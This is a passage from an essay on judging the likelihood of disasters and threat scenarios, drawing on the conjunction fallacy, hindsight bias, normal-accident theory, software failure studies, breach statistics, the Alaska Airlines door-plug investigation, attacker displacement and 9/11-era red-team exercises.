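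Students playing for real money could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which made the mix of colours look more like the die. The longer sequence can never win unless the shorter one does too, but 65 percent of these students chose it. Better statistical training made the same mistake less common in the Linda problem, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

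Two of the experiments used forecasts much like the scenarios in a threat model:

- In April 1982, students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average was 2.2 percent. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent.
- That July, 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who saw only the break gave it 0.14 percent. Those who saw a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the break gave the pair 0.47 percent, more than three times as much.

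Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an invasion is to lead to a break in diplomatic relations than how likely both are to happen. The first probability is fairly high, and it increases people's estimate of the second. A cause or motive raises an outcome's apparent likelihood most when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted.

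We can't tell from the forecasts which group was wrong. The people who estimated the chance of a flood may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, their 2.2 percent was too low for the same reason that "all other problems" got too small a share. Both groups could be wrong, since people tend to underestimate a path to disaster until somebody mentions it and to overestimate it once somebody tells it as a good story.

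In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named a related error *good-story bias*, the tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that make a good story and underestimate that of dull ones. He argued for this without testing it experimentally, but the study of forecasters supports part of it, since they rated a diplomatic event more likely when an added invasion turned it into a story. Damage to a generator's switchgear in a basement makes a dull story, but it was a large part of what went wrong at Fukushima.

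Contrived-looking scenarios are therefore at a disadvantage at every stage. Planners tend to leave them off the list, and the details that would make them exact often make them sound silly. The conjunction fallacy mainly makes people overrate neat scenarios, in which each step leads naturally to the next. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

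### Every day is improbable

Suppose a description of an uneventful night shift at a chemical plant includes twenty independent details, each equally likely to go either way, such as whether it rains before midnight and which of two operators makes the coffee. The probability of that exact combination is about one in a million. But nearly every night is uneventful, and nobody who read the description the next morning would call it far-fetched.

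We can therefore infer little about the probability of a class of events from the low probability of one exact story. The class must be at least as probable as the story, and it can be far more so. Someone who wrote out the *Dali*'s failures before the event, down to the label and the timing in seconds, would have had to give them an extremely small probability. The probability of the class, a ship bringing down the Key Bridge, was about one in 340 a year.

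Comparing a detailed strange story with a brief ordinary one is also unfair. "The label, the fuel pump and the stuck anchor" sounds much less likely than "the helmsman made a mistake", but a real mistake by a helmsman would involve just as many details. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and the advice suits planners too.

Some scenarios still look contrived after this correction. Removing every detail that the loss does not need helps show why. In the burglary with the decorator, the burglar needed an open upstairs window, something to climb, and a silent alarm. It doesn't matter who opened the window or why the alarm was off. If the trimmed story still looks contrived, the reason is usually an unfamiliar mechanism or a coincidence, which need different checks.

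A mechanism that is unfamiliar to a planner may be familiar to others, so the planner should find out whether it works, as American officers could have done with torpedoes in shallow water. If it doesn't, the planner has a good reason to drop the scenario.

Whether a coincidence is rare enough to ignore depends on how often each condition holds and whether the conditions are connected. Suppose an upstairs window is open on 5 percent of nights, there is something nearby to climb on 20 percent, and the alarm is off on 30 percent. If the three are independent, they coincide on 0.3 percent of nights, so a burglar could get in this way about one night a year. They would coincide more often if they were connected, for example if the owner hires decorators who bring ladders in summer, when the windows are more likely to be open. If each condition held on only one night in a thousand and they were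 independent, the owner could safely ignore the risk.

Planners should be careful with very small probabilities that come from intuition alone, because they may reflect little more than difficulty picturing the event. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 percent of the time.

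### Two traps with long chains

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, suggests asking how many details a favourite futurist adds to each prediction. This is a good way to check a forecast, which is wrong if any of its details is wrong, but a poor way to check a threat model, because the loss may happen even if none of the details in anyone's story come true.

Suppose a burglar has to reach a house unseen, get in, avoid the alarm, find the jewellery and get away. Suppose also that the described way of doing each thing has a probability of 0.5 if the earlier steps have succeeded. The whole story then has a probability of

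*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03*

or about 3 percent. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the probability of this exact burglary. A burglar who finds one window locked can try the next. If there are three independent ways to complete each step, each with a probability of 0.5, a step fails only when all three do. Its probability is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the probability of completing all five steps is

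*0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51*

or about 51 percent. With *n* steps and *k* independent routes through each, all of probability *p*, the general formula is *(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ*. The trap is to work out the 3 percent and report it as the risk of burglary. (Disputes over multi-step arguments about AI often turn on this.)

Counting the links in an argument can also mislead, because some links are hardly uncertain. An appendix to *Existential Risks* sets out, in eleven links, how evolution might one day eliminate the activities people value. One link is that human evolution is slow because humans reproduce slowly, and another is a distinction between two meanings of "outcompeted". Someone who gave each link a probability of 0.9 would get 31 percent for the whole argument, but part of that reduction would come from treating a definition as uncertain.

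The opposite mistake is to keep inventing alternatives until almost any loss looks probable. If the burglar has three routes through each step, each with a probability of only 0.05, the chain succeeds about once in 17,000 attempts. With fifty such routes for every step, it succeeds 67 percent of the time. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1972 complaint that opponents of a nuclear project could destroy it "simply by exercising their imaginations". They also suggest that an engineer who lists the unlikely ways buried waste might escape could alarm an audience that had never thought of most of them.

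Three checks help against invented routes. One is checking whether the routes are really separate. If all three of the burglar's routes through a step are certain to work when the street is dark and fail when it isn't, they amount to one route. If the chance of darkness is 0.5, the step's probability is 0.5 again, and if every step is like this, the probability of the whole chain falls back to 3 percent.

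The planner should also put the same effort into listing what could prevent the harm. *Support Theory* reports that people judge a hypothesis less probable when the alternative to it is broken down into specific possibilities. Someone who has listed ten ways past the alarm should try to list ten things that might stop a burglar, such as a neighbour who is awake.

The last check is whether the estimates add up to a plausible total. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The average estimates for the four outcomes were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent, although only one outcome could happen. Planners who judge a hundred failure paths one at a time and add up the answers could overestimate the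 total risk in the same way. If their total implies a burglary every month on a street that has had two in ten years, they should cut the estimates, unless something about the street has changed.

### The same event afterwards

Once a disaster has happened, the scenario that sounded contrived can seem inevitable. *Hindsight bias*, another essay on GreaterWrong, describes a 1975 study of this by Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different one of these was the real outcome, and a fifth group was told nothing. All five groups then said what probability they would have given each outcome beforehand.

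According to *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of the original paper), people who were given an account of events and told how it ended gave that ending a higher probability, whether or not it was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant, largely without realizing it. The same account could therefore make any of four endings look fairly predictable. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism".

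The effect on judgments about unfamiliar history is less certain than its fame suggests, because later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants in its main test of the 1975 work. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that the original experiment was hard to reproduce.

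In an introduction to his papers on hindsight, also called *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work. He credits the book with explaining how hindsight led people to blame Kimmel for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

Hindsight also makes it hard to test claim (b), that the paths of disasters look contrived beforehand. Anyone who now judges how the *Dali*'s blackout would have sounded in 2023 knows that the bridge fell, which probably makes the blackout sound less far-fetched than it would have then. The investigators' second-by-second detail makes it sound more far-fetched. In a fairer test, engineers would read equally long descriptions of invented accidents and real ones they had never heard of, then judge which were far-fetched.

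Until somebody runs such a test, judgments written down before the event are better evidence than memories of what seemed obvious. For example, the minutes of Baltimore's harbour safety committee record what the bridge's owner said about large ships in 2006, before the bridge collapsed.

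## How many disasters were ordinary and foreseen

People sometimes describe a disaster in plain words before it happens. Whoever asked the managers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* for lights to show whether the bow doors were shut presumably had something like this in mind:

> A car ferry puts to sea with its bow doors open, and water floods the car deck.

No competent planner would call that case far-fetched, since its mechanism is familiar and it needs hardly any coincidence. The managers refused because of the expense, and they could have done so while fully believing in the danger, so Schelling's circle isn't needed to explain their decision.

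The *Herald* disaster sounds more contrived when it is described with Reason's full list of contributing conditions, some of which may have made the difference between a flooded deck and a capsized ship. But a manager who had only a one-line description of the accident would have known what equipment to buy.

If most disasters resemble the *Herald*, claim (b) is wrong and claim (a) is in trouble. Several researchers have argued something close to that.

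### Warnings that nobody acted on

The British sociologist Barry Turner investigated a series of disasters in the 1970s and found unheeded warnings before each one, as Downer recounts. Acting on the warnings would have averted the disasters, so Turner called them "failures of foresight". Other researchers then tried to explain why people miss such warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, for example, described how organisations gradually come to accept warning signs, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) hold that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents.

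Turner's finding is evidence against the idea that disasters come without warning. Its implications for claim (b) are less clear, because people ignore warnings for different reasons. TEPCO had an estimate of a 15-metre wave and treated it as doubtful, so at Fukushima there was a warning and the scenario also looked contrived. The ferry's managers didn't want to pay for the lights. A tally of unheeded warnings would count both cases as evidence against the idea that disasters look far-fetched beforehand, but only the ferry case is.

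Warnings are also much easier to pick out after a disaster. Suppose a company receives 500 safety warnings a year and has a disaster every twenty years, each preceded by five warnings that described it correctly. A researcher could truthfully report that every disaster had been foreseen. Yet only five in every 10,000 warnings would have pointed to a disaster, so a manager who dismissed any one of them would almost always have been right. According to Downer, Turner himself thought that acting on warnings in time often raised intractable practical problems.

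### How few accidents are "normal"

Perrow thought that only a minority of accidents were what he called normal accidents, in which small faults combine by chance. These seem to offer the best support for the thesis that disasters look contrived before they happen, but, as Downer notes, Perrow did not count the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal in India or the explosions at Chernobyl among them. The other kinds included what he called component failure accidents, in which one part fails and others follow predictably. He blamed these on institutional shortcomings and thought rigorous testing and inspection could prevent them.

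The sociologist Andrew Hopkins is a harsher critic. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, makes five complaints:

- The theory covers only a very small category of accidents.
- Its concepts are so loosely defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers.
- In some crucial respects it appears to be wrong.
- Attempts to broaden it, by adding ideas about power and interest groups, replace it with a different theory.
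- It is of little use to policymakers.

Downer accepts that the category is small but does not consider this a defect, because other researchers can explain the accidents it leaves out. He thinks the concept can be useful even when people dispute whether a particular accident fits it. He also sees a policy advantage in the theory, because it makes analysts admit that some accidents cannot be prevented.

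His defence of the loose concepts is the least convincing. Perrow gave the faulty cargo-door latch of the DC-10 airliner as an example of a normal accident that happened more than once. Downer disagrees, because the latch was a single point of failure. If the theory's author and one of its main defenders disagree about this case, any count of normal accidents will depend heavily on who does the counting. Even the standard example is open to dispute, as the title of Hopkins (2001), *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, suggests. One can describe that accident as a coincidence of stuck valves and misleading lights, or equally as the result of a warning about Davis-Besse never reaching the operators who needed it, which would make it the kind of disaster Turner described.

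Hopkins's objection about scope is the relevant one here, and Perrow had largely conceded it. But it weakens claim (a) less than it might seem to, because an unexpected path need not involve a coincidence of small faults. Neither the raid on Pearl Harbor nor the cracks in the roof of Flight 243 involved one. We therefore can't infer how rare surprising accidents are from the rarity of Perrow's normal accidents.

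### Error handlers that nobody had tested

Studies of disasters usually focus on famous cases, but Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) took a random sample for *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. From the developers' records, they drew 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 in five widely used systems. These systems store or process data across many computers and are supposed to survive the loss of any one of them. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

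In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and correctly signalled an error that need not have been serious, but the code meant to handle the error made it catastrophic.

| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The error handler did nothing, or only wrote a line in a log | 25% |
| It shut down the whole system because it caught too many kinds of error | 8% |
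| Its programmer had left a note to finish it later | 2% |
| It had another fault that would have shown up the first time anyone ran it | 23% |
| It had a complex fault | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58 percent, the share of failures that simple tests or code reviews would have caught. One of the unfinished handlers brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. The programmers had foreseen the errors, since they had written code to check for them in all but one case, but Yuan and colleagues found that the programmers were "often simply sloppy" about handling them.

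The same sample also contains good evidence for the thesis, even though this finding seems to defeat it. Of all 198 failures, 77 percent needed more than one event to set them off, and in 88 percent of those the events had to come in a particular order. In one catastrophic case, a server had to take over a block of data and fail at just the wrong moment, and then another server had to open the same block. This produced a rare error, and its handler shut down the entire database.

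A tester could have spent years trying to guess that sequence, but would have found the fault at once by forcing the error handler to run. Yuan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the error handler to a test that reaches it. As with the *Dali* and the bridge pier, the weak point was ordinary even though the path to it looked contrived.

They also looked for trouble before it happened, which Turner could not do. They wrote a program that searches code for the simplest of these mistakes and ran it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers have fixed or confirmed 143 of them. Hindsight can't explain these findings, because no disaster had yet drawn attention to them.

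The sample has only 48 catastrophes, so the true share that simple tests would catch could easily be anywhere from about 44 to 72 percent. Of the 48, 21 came from one system, HBase. The researchers also left out failures that users discussed only in forums, which they say often result from trivial mistakes. Including those would probably have raised the share of failures with ordinary causes.

### Known ways into company networks

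A far larger collection of failures appears in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries, mostly from 2025. For years the standard example of an ordinary breach was an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. That is no longer the most common way in:

| How the attacker first got in | Share of breaches |
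|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in software | 31% |
| Phishing (tricking people with fake messages) | 16% |
| Using stolen or guessed passwords | 13% |
| Pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) | 6% |

Exploited flaws ranked first for the first time in the history of Verizon's report, up from 20 percent the year before. Security Point Break (2026) points out that password abuse fell partly because Verizon has begun to count pretexting separately. But password abuse and pretexting together still account for only 19 percent.

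An exploited flaw can be as ordinary as a stolen password. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws that Verizon looked at, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. But the typical organisation had 50 percent more of these flaws to deal with. Outside suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts.

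Some of the 31 percent will have involved flaws that nobody had listed, and those may count as unexpected paths. The four methods in the table also account for only about two thirds of breaches, assuming they don't overlap. But there is little sign of attackers turning to exotic techniques, even with help from AI, and they have little reason to while familiar methods still work. When attackers used AI to write malicious software, the typical result used a technique already found in at least 55 known programs. Less than 2.5 percent of cases involved a technique with at most one known example.

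### Why the pattern should grow with maturity

These findings conflict with claim (a) only if the claim is meant to apply to every system. At the chemical plant, it held only when the defences stopped more than 99 percent of accidents by obvious paths, and a company that takes six weeks to fix a flaw on a public list is unlikely to do that well.

The pattern should therefore be weak in poorly guarded fields and grow stronger as a field matures. Maturity here has to mean how much of the obvious danger the defences stop, not how old the field is. People have been sailing ships for thousands of years, and the captain of the *Herald* still couldn't see whether the doors were shut. The total number of failures should also fall as their causes get stranger. A field with many strange failures has some other problem, such as a misunderstanding of how its equipment works.

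Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes how each improvement in the reliability of civil aircraft makes the remaining problems more obscure. To build a system that fails at most once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand whatever might happen to it in that time. To make it ten times as reliable, they must also understand things that happen only once in 100,000 hours, such as an unusual climate that corrodes a material in an unexpected way. Accident rates imply that the critical systems of modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours, which requires four more tenfold improvements.

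Downer thinks manufacturers made jetliners this reliable by studying their accidents and close calls for decades, accepting findings of fault, and giving up tempting new materials and designs to stay with ones they understood. Each investigation taught engineers to recognise a cause of failure, which they then removed. As a result, he says, when a manufacturer is responsible for a jetliner's failure, the reason is almost always a well-founded belief that turned out to be wrong, as on Flight 243.

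The table sets aviation beside the less defended fields.

| Field | State of the basic defences | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner design | Critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours | Obscure, according to Downer |
| Distributed data systems | Heavily tested, except for many error handlers | Unusual sequence of events reaches an ordinary fault |
| Company networks | A quarter of listed flaws fully fixed | Mostly familiar methods |
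| Car ferries in 1987 | No light to show whether the doors were shut | Ship sails with its doors open |

The four fields fall in the order the maturity condition predicts, but four is a small sample, and one ferry is little evidence about a whole industry. The aviation entry rests on Downer's expert judgement rather than a count, and it leaves out accidents caused by pilots, weather or poor maintenance by airlines, which may well be more ordinary. Downer himself makes an exception of Boeing's 737 MAX, attributing its two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, to avoidable shortcomings in the design.

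A better test would follow one field over several decades. Researchers would check each accident against the hazards that engineers had listed beforehand. If the maturity condition is right, the share of accidents that took unlisted paths should rise as the accident rate falls. Aviation and nuclear power probably have good enough archives for this.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a roughly door-sized panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

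Early reports suggested that someone had left out the bolts. Downer, writing before the investigators had finished, found this more worrying than a mysterious failure. Fitting bolts properly is about the easiest part of making an aircraft reliable, and a manufacturer that gets it wrong has probably made other basic mistakes too. He warned against drawing large conclusions from small samples, but he thought the failure supported accounts of a company whose culture had shifted from engineers towards managers with business degrees.

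A single ordinary accident at the chemical plant is strong evidence that its defences have decayed. If those defences go from stopping 99.9 percent of accidents by obvious paths to stopping only 90 percent, such accidents become 100 times as likely. An outsider who thought the chance of this decay was 1 percent should raise it to about 50 percent after one obvious accident. An accident by an obscure path should leave the estimate at 1 percent, because obscure accidents are equally common whether or not those defences have decayed.

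This reasoning could never be proved wrong if we took a strange failure as confirmation that a field was mature and an ordinary one as evidence that it no longer was. Somebody has to examine the defences separately from the strangeness of the failure, as investigators did for the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so others could repair some nearby rivets. Opening it meant taking out four bolts. Company rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody made one. On 19 September 2023 someone closed the plug without the bolts, when no one from the only team allowed to work on doors was on duty. The next day an inspector, with no record that anyone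 had opened the plug, cleared the area for insulation, which then hid the fact that the bolts were missing. Over later flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

Just one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025). They were backups for one another, but a single oversight removed them all.

Downer was right about the bolts and mostly right about the basics. Boeing's instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than rules. The company had revised them substantially 11 times in ten years without fixing the problem. Door workers learned rare tasks only if one happened to come up, and the one person who usually opened door plugs was on leave. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted each of Boeing's remedies. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded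 68 suspected violations at the factory, but none concerned these instructions. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

It is less clear whether the defences had *decayed*. Trouble with the removal instructions went back at least ten years, so that defence may never have worked well. But the workforce had become less experienced. Boeing lost employees after the 737 MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired many people with no manufacturing background and did not assess the risks.

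The NTSB could neither confirm nor reject Downer's account of the culture. It had planned to survey Boeing's workers in October 2024, but a strike began about two weeks before. By December the NTSB judged that answers would no longer reflect conditions when someone left out the bolts, so it cancelled the survey. Of the few production workers it interviewed, several said they felt comfortable raising concerns, and others said they feared reprisals. A separate expert panel had reported a gap between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, but it had studied a different part of the company.

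The NTSB also lists six barriers that failed, but the failures were not independent. Without a removal record there was no reason to inspect the plug, and Boeing had known for years that workers sometimes failed to make the records. Listing details such as an expert on leave, an empty shift and an insulation blanket can therefore make the accident look more contrived than it was. Since the accident, Boeing has designed devices that hold the plug down even without its bolts and stop workers from fitting the wall panels until the devices are engaged. It has also designed cords that leave any removed bolts hanging in plain sight. Boeing could design these fixes without knowing who opened the plug, which the investigators never found out.

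## Attackers who search for gaps, and red teams that imitate them

The door plug's missing bolts stayed hidden for more than three months because nobody was looking for them. Burglars, spies and terrorists search for such gaps, and they can find and use a failure path that would almost never occur by accident. Accident rates can therefore badly underestimate the danger from attackers.

### Chance and search

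In the earlier burglary example, a burglar who came on a random night and hoped to find a ladder had a 0.3 percent chance of getting in through an upstairs window. A more patient burglar brings a ladder and walks past every evening, waiting until the window is open (5 percent of nights) and no alarm light shows in the hall (30 percent). Those two conditions coincide on 1.5 percent of nights. If the nights are independent, the chance of at least one suitable night within a year is

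*1 − (1 − 0.015)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.996*

The owner is as careless as before, but the burglar has removed the need for one coincidence by bringing the ladder and has waited for the others to happen.

At the plant with 500 minor faults, chance produces a dangerous set of three faults about once in 130 years, but two faults from such a set are present on about two days a year. A saboteur on the staff who knew the dangerous sets and could cause the third fault would have about two opportunities a year.

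Searching takes effort, though, and this limits what attackers find. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c* and works with probability *q*. A success then takes 1/*q* attempts on average and costs *c*/*q*. If a success is worth *V*, the search pays when

*V > c / q*

If an attempt costs £10 and one in a thousand works, each success costs £10,000 on average. That is a low price for a bank's records but far too much for the contents of a garden shed. A weakness's obscurity protects its owner only while finding the weakness costs more than exploiting it would earn. The rule also assumes that failed attempts have no further consequences. If failure can mean prison, *c* is far higher, which is one reason burglars don't try a thousand front doors.

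### Guarding the bank and losing the museum

Attackers can also change targets. Suppose a gang could steal £10 million from a bank or £6 million from a museum. A robbery succeeds 80 percent of the time at an unguarded building and 10 percent of the time at a guarded one. The town can afford one guard. The table shows the gang's expected takings, in millions of pounds.

| Where the guard is | Bank | Museum | What the gang does |
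|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8.0 | 4.8 | Robs the bank |
| Always at the bank | 1.0 | 4.8 | Robs the museum |
| At the bank two nights in three, otherwise at the museum | 3.3 | 3.4 | Robs the museum, but gains little by choosing |

The guard at the bank cuts the expected loss there by £7 million. The town would save all of that if the danger were fire, but against robbers it saves only £3.2 million, because they go to the museum instead. Moving the guard around at random works better, provided the robbers can't see where the guard is that night.

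Something similar seems to have happened after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993) found that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, hostage sieges, and assassinations. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) argues that rational terrorists switch to other kinds of attack when one kind becomes harder to carry out. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complicated attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the detectors left the total number of incidents unchanged.

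The detectors may still have been worth installing. A count of incidents gives a kidnapping the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner, which endangers many more people. Many hijackers also wanted to be flown to another country for asylum, which an assassination would not have achieved. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackers with various motives, found that people were less likely to attempt a hijacking once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. The detectors probably stopped some people altogether and diverted others to other kinds of attack.

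### A shared belief about hijackers

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

*Adaptation*, a section of the official inquiry's report, describes the airlines' several layers of defence. A computer program picked out suspicious passengers from among those who checked in bags. Staff then screened those bags for explosives or kept them off the plane until the passenger had boarded, which stops only a bomber who is unwilling to die. Staff no longer had to search these passengers' hand luggage. At the checkpoints, the airlines' guide allowed knives with blades under four inches, which the FAA did not consider menacing. Crews were trained to follow a "Common Strategy" during a hijacking,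 which was to accommodate the hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military.

The last layer was the air force. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* (2004) describes a procedure in which a fighter would follow a hijacked aircraft from five miles behind and watch where it went. The procedure assumed that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that officials would have time to pass requests up and down two chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the aircraft as a missile.

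Most of these layers depended on the belief that hijackers wanted to negotiate and live, so that belief was a common cause, much like the mistaken belief about cracks in the roof of Flight 243. Crews' experience with scores of hijackings since the 1960s supported it, and according to the FAA, the longer a hijacking went on, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But hijackers, unlike cracks in metal, can study what airlines expect of them and take advantage of mistakes. The September 11 hijackers reportedly had instructions to use items that checkpoints would not detect.

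Strengthening one layer without changing the belief might have achieved little. When officials discussed reinforced cockpit doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee said he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

### Imagined, but not worked through

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* blames the attacks partly on a failure of imagination, but its evidence shows that several people had imagined something similar. An accomplice in an earlier bomb plot told Philippine police in 1995 that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options. Its analysts thought this unlikely because they shared the common assumption that hijackers want to bargain, and a suicide hijacking would give al-Qaeda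 no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners.

The Commission recommends making imagination a routine. Analysts should think about how an enemy could launch a surprise attack, identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. The first step is a job for a *red team*, people or programs assigned to find failure paths that the defenders missed, often by thinking as an enemy would. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. The Commission believes that if it had, it would soon have noticed that the terrorists' main difficulty was finding a suicide pilot who could fly a large jet. Flight lessons would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In August 2001 the CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested after suspicious behaviour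 at a Minnesota flight school, but the briefing had no effect on the warnings.

The Commission already knew which plot to analyse when it wrote this. A red team in 2000 would also have worked through truck bombs, boats and poisons, each with its own list of signs. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one theory among many, since there were tens or hundreds of thousands of threat warnings. Even so, it is much easier to investigate whether anyone suspicious is learning to fly a jet than whether terrorists will crash a plane into a building.

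### The exercise that planners turned down

Records confirm that in April 2001, US military planners rejected an exercise scenario in which terrorists crashed a hijacked airliner into the Pentagon. The scenario resembled the September 11 attacks but differed from them in important ways.

The rejection became public in 2004, when a watchdog group released an e-mail written a week after the attacks. The Mail & Guardian names the writer as Terry Ropes, a special operations officer who had worked temporarily at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace. Ropes wrote that NORAD's exercise developers had wanted the scenario, but that Pacific Command thought it would distract from the exercise's objectives and officers on the Joint Staff called it too unrealistic. *Pentagon crash 'too unrealistic'* (Bender, 2004) reports that a Pentagon spokesman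 confirmed the rejection but said the reason was that the scenario "would have become a whole exercise in and of itself". The 9/11 Commission identifies the exercise as Positive Force 01 and says the scenario was rejected both because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and because it was considered unrealistic.

| | Rejected scenario | 11 September |
|---|---|---|
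| Method | Hijackers crash an airliner into a building | The same |
| Target | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and both main towers of the World Trade Center |
| Aircraft | One | Four |
| Where the flight began | Overseas | Airports on the US east coast |
| Time to respond | Enough to identify and intercept the plane, planners assumed | Nine minutes at most from the first call to the military |

The scenario correctly included the part that people found hardest to believe. But its flight started overseas, which would have left more time to respond, and lack of time was a large part of the problem on the day. According to CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*, the exercise was meant to help military leaders respond if the Pentagon's operations centres were out of action, so the crash would have been background. Players might have practised working without the Pentagon and learned nothing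 about stopping a plane.

NORAD had already rehearsed similar attacks. OODA Loop, a security news site, summarises reports that in the two years before September 2001 it ran drills with hijacked airliners as weapons, including one with the World Trade Center as a target. In the Associated Press' *NORAD Trained for Hijacking Event Before Terrorist Attacks* (2001), NORAD's commander described a drill with a plane from a foreign airport, which gave the fighters more time than they had on September 11. A former member of the Commission's staff argues in the blog post *9-11* that hijackings in such exercises mostly happened only on paper and prepared nobody for the real attacks. One more exercise with an overseas hijacking in April probably would not have helped.

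Danielle Brian, who ran the watchdog, went further in her *POGO letter to Hon. Thomas K. Kean*, the Commission's chairman. She asked why the Joint Chiefs had prevented NORAD from preparing for what "we now know was a very likely" attack, a judgment of likelihood that shows hindsight bias.

A less famous exercise was more relevant. In 1998 Clarke gathered officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service and gave them this scenario:

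> Terrorists seize a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, load it with explosives and fly it towards Washington.

The flight began inside the country, so there was little time. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia but would need the President to say what the pilots were allowed to do, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Three years later, an officer asked his general for permission to launch fighters towards New York. The general recalled replying, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later".

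### Who may call a scenario unrealistic

Positive Force 01 shows how a strange scenario can be dropped from an exercise without anyone deciding that it is impossible. Sponsors of large exercises want to practise something in particular, and a scenario that takes over the exercise stops them from doing so. This is a fair reason to move the scenario to a cheaper exercise, such as a tabletop discussion like Clarke's. Anyone who objects instead that the scenario is too unrealistic should have to say which step could not happen. In this case they might have said that no hijacker would choose to die, and someone could have replied that truck bombers had already chosen to.

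Sometimes organisers accept a strange scenario and then overrule the result. In the summer of 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined live forces with computer simulation and cost about $250 million. Micah Zenko recounts it in *Red Team* (2015). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them. He struck first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats, and the simulation recorded sixteen American ships sunk. The controllers refloated the ships, resumed the game and restricted what the red side could do. Van Riper stepped down in protest.

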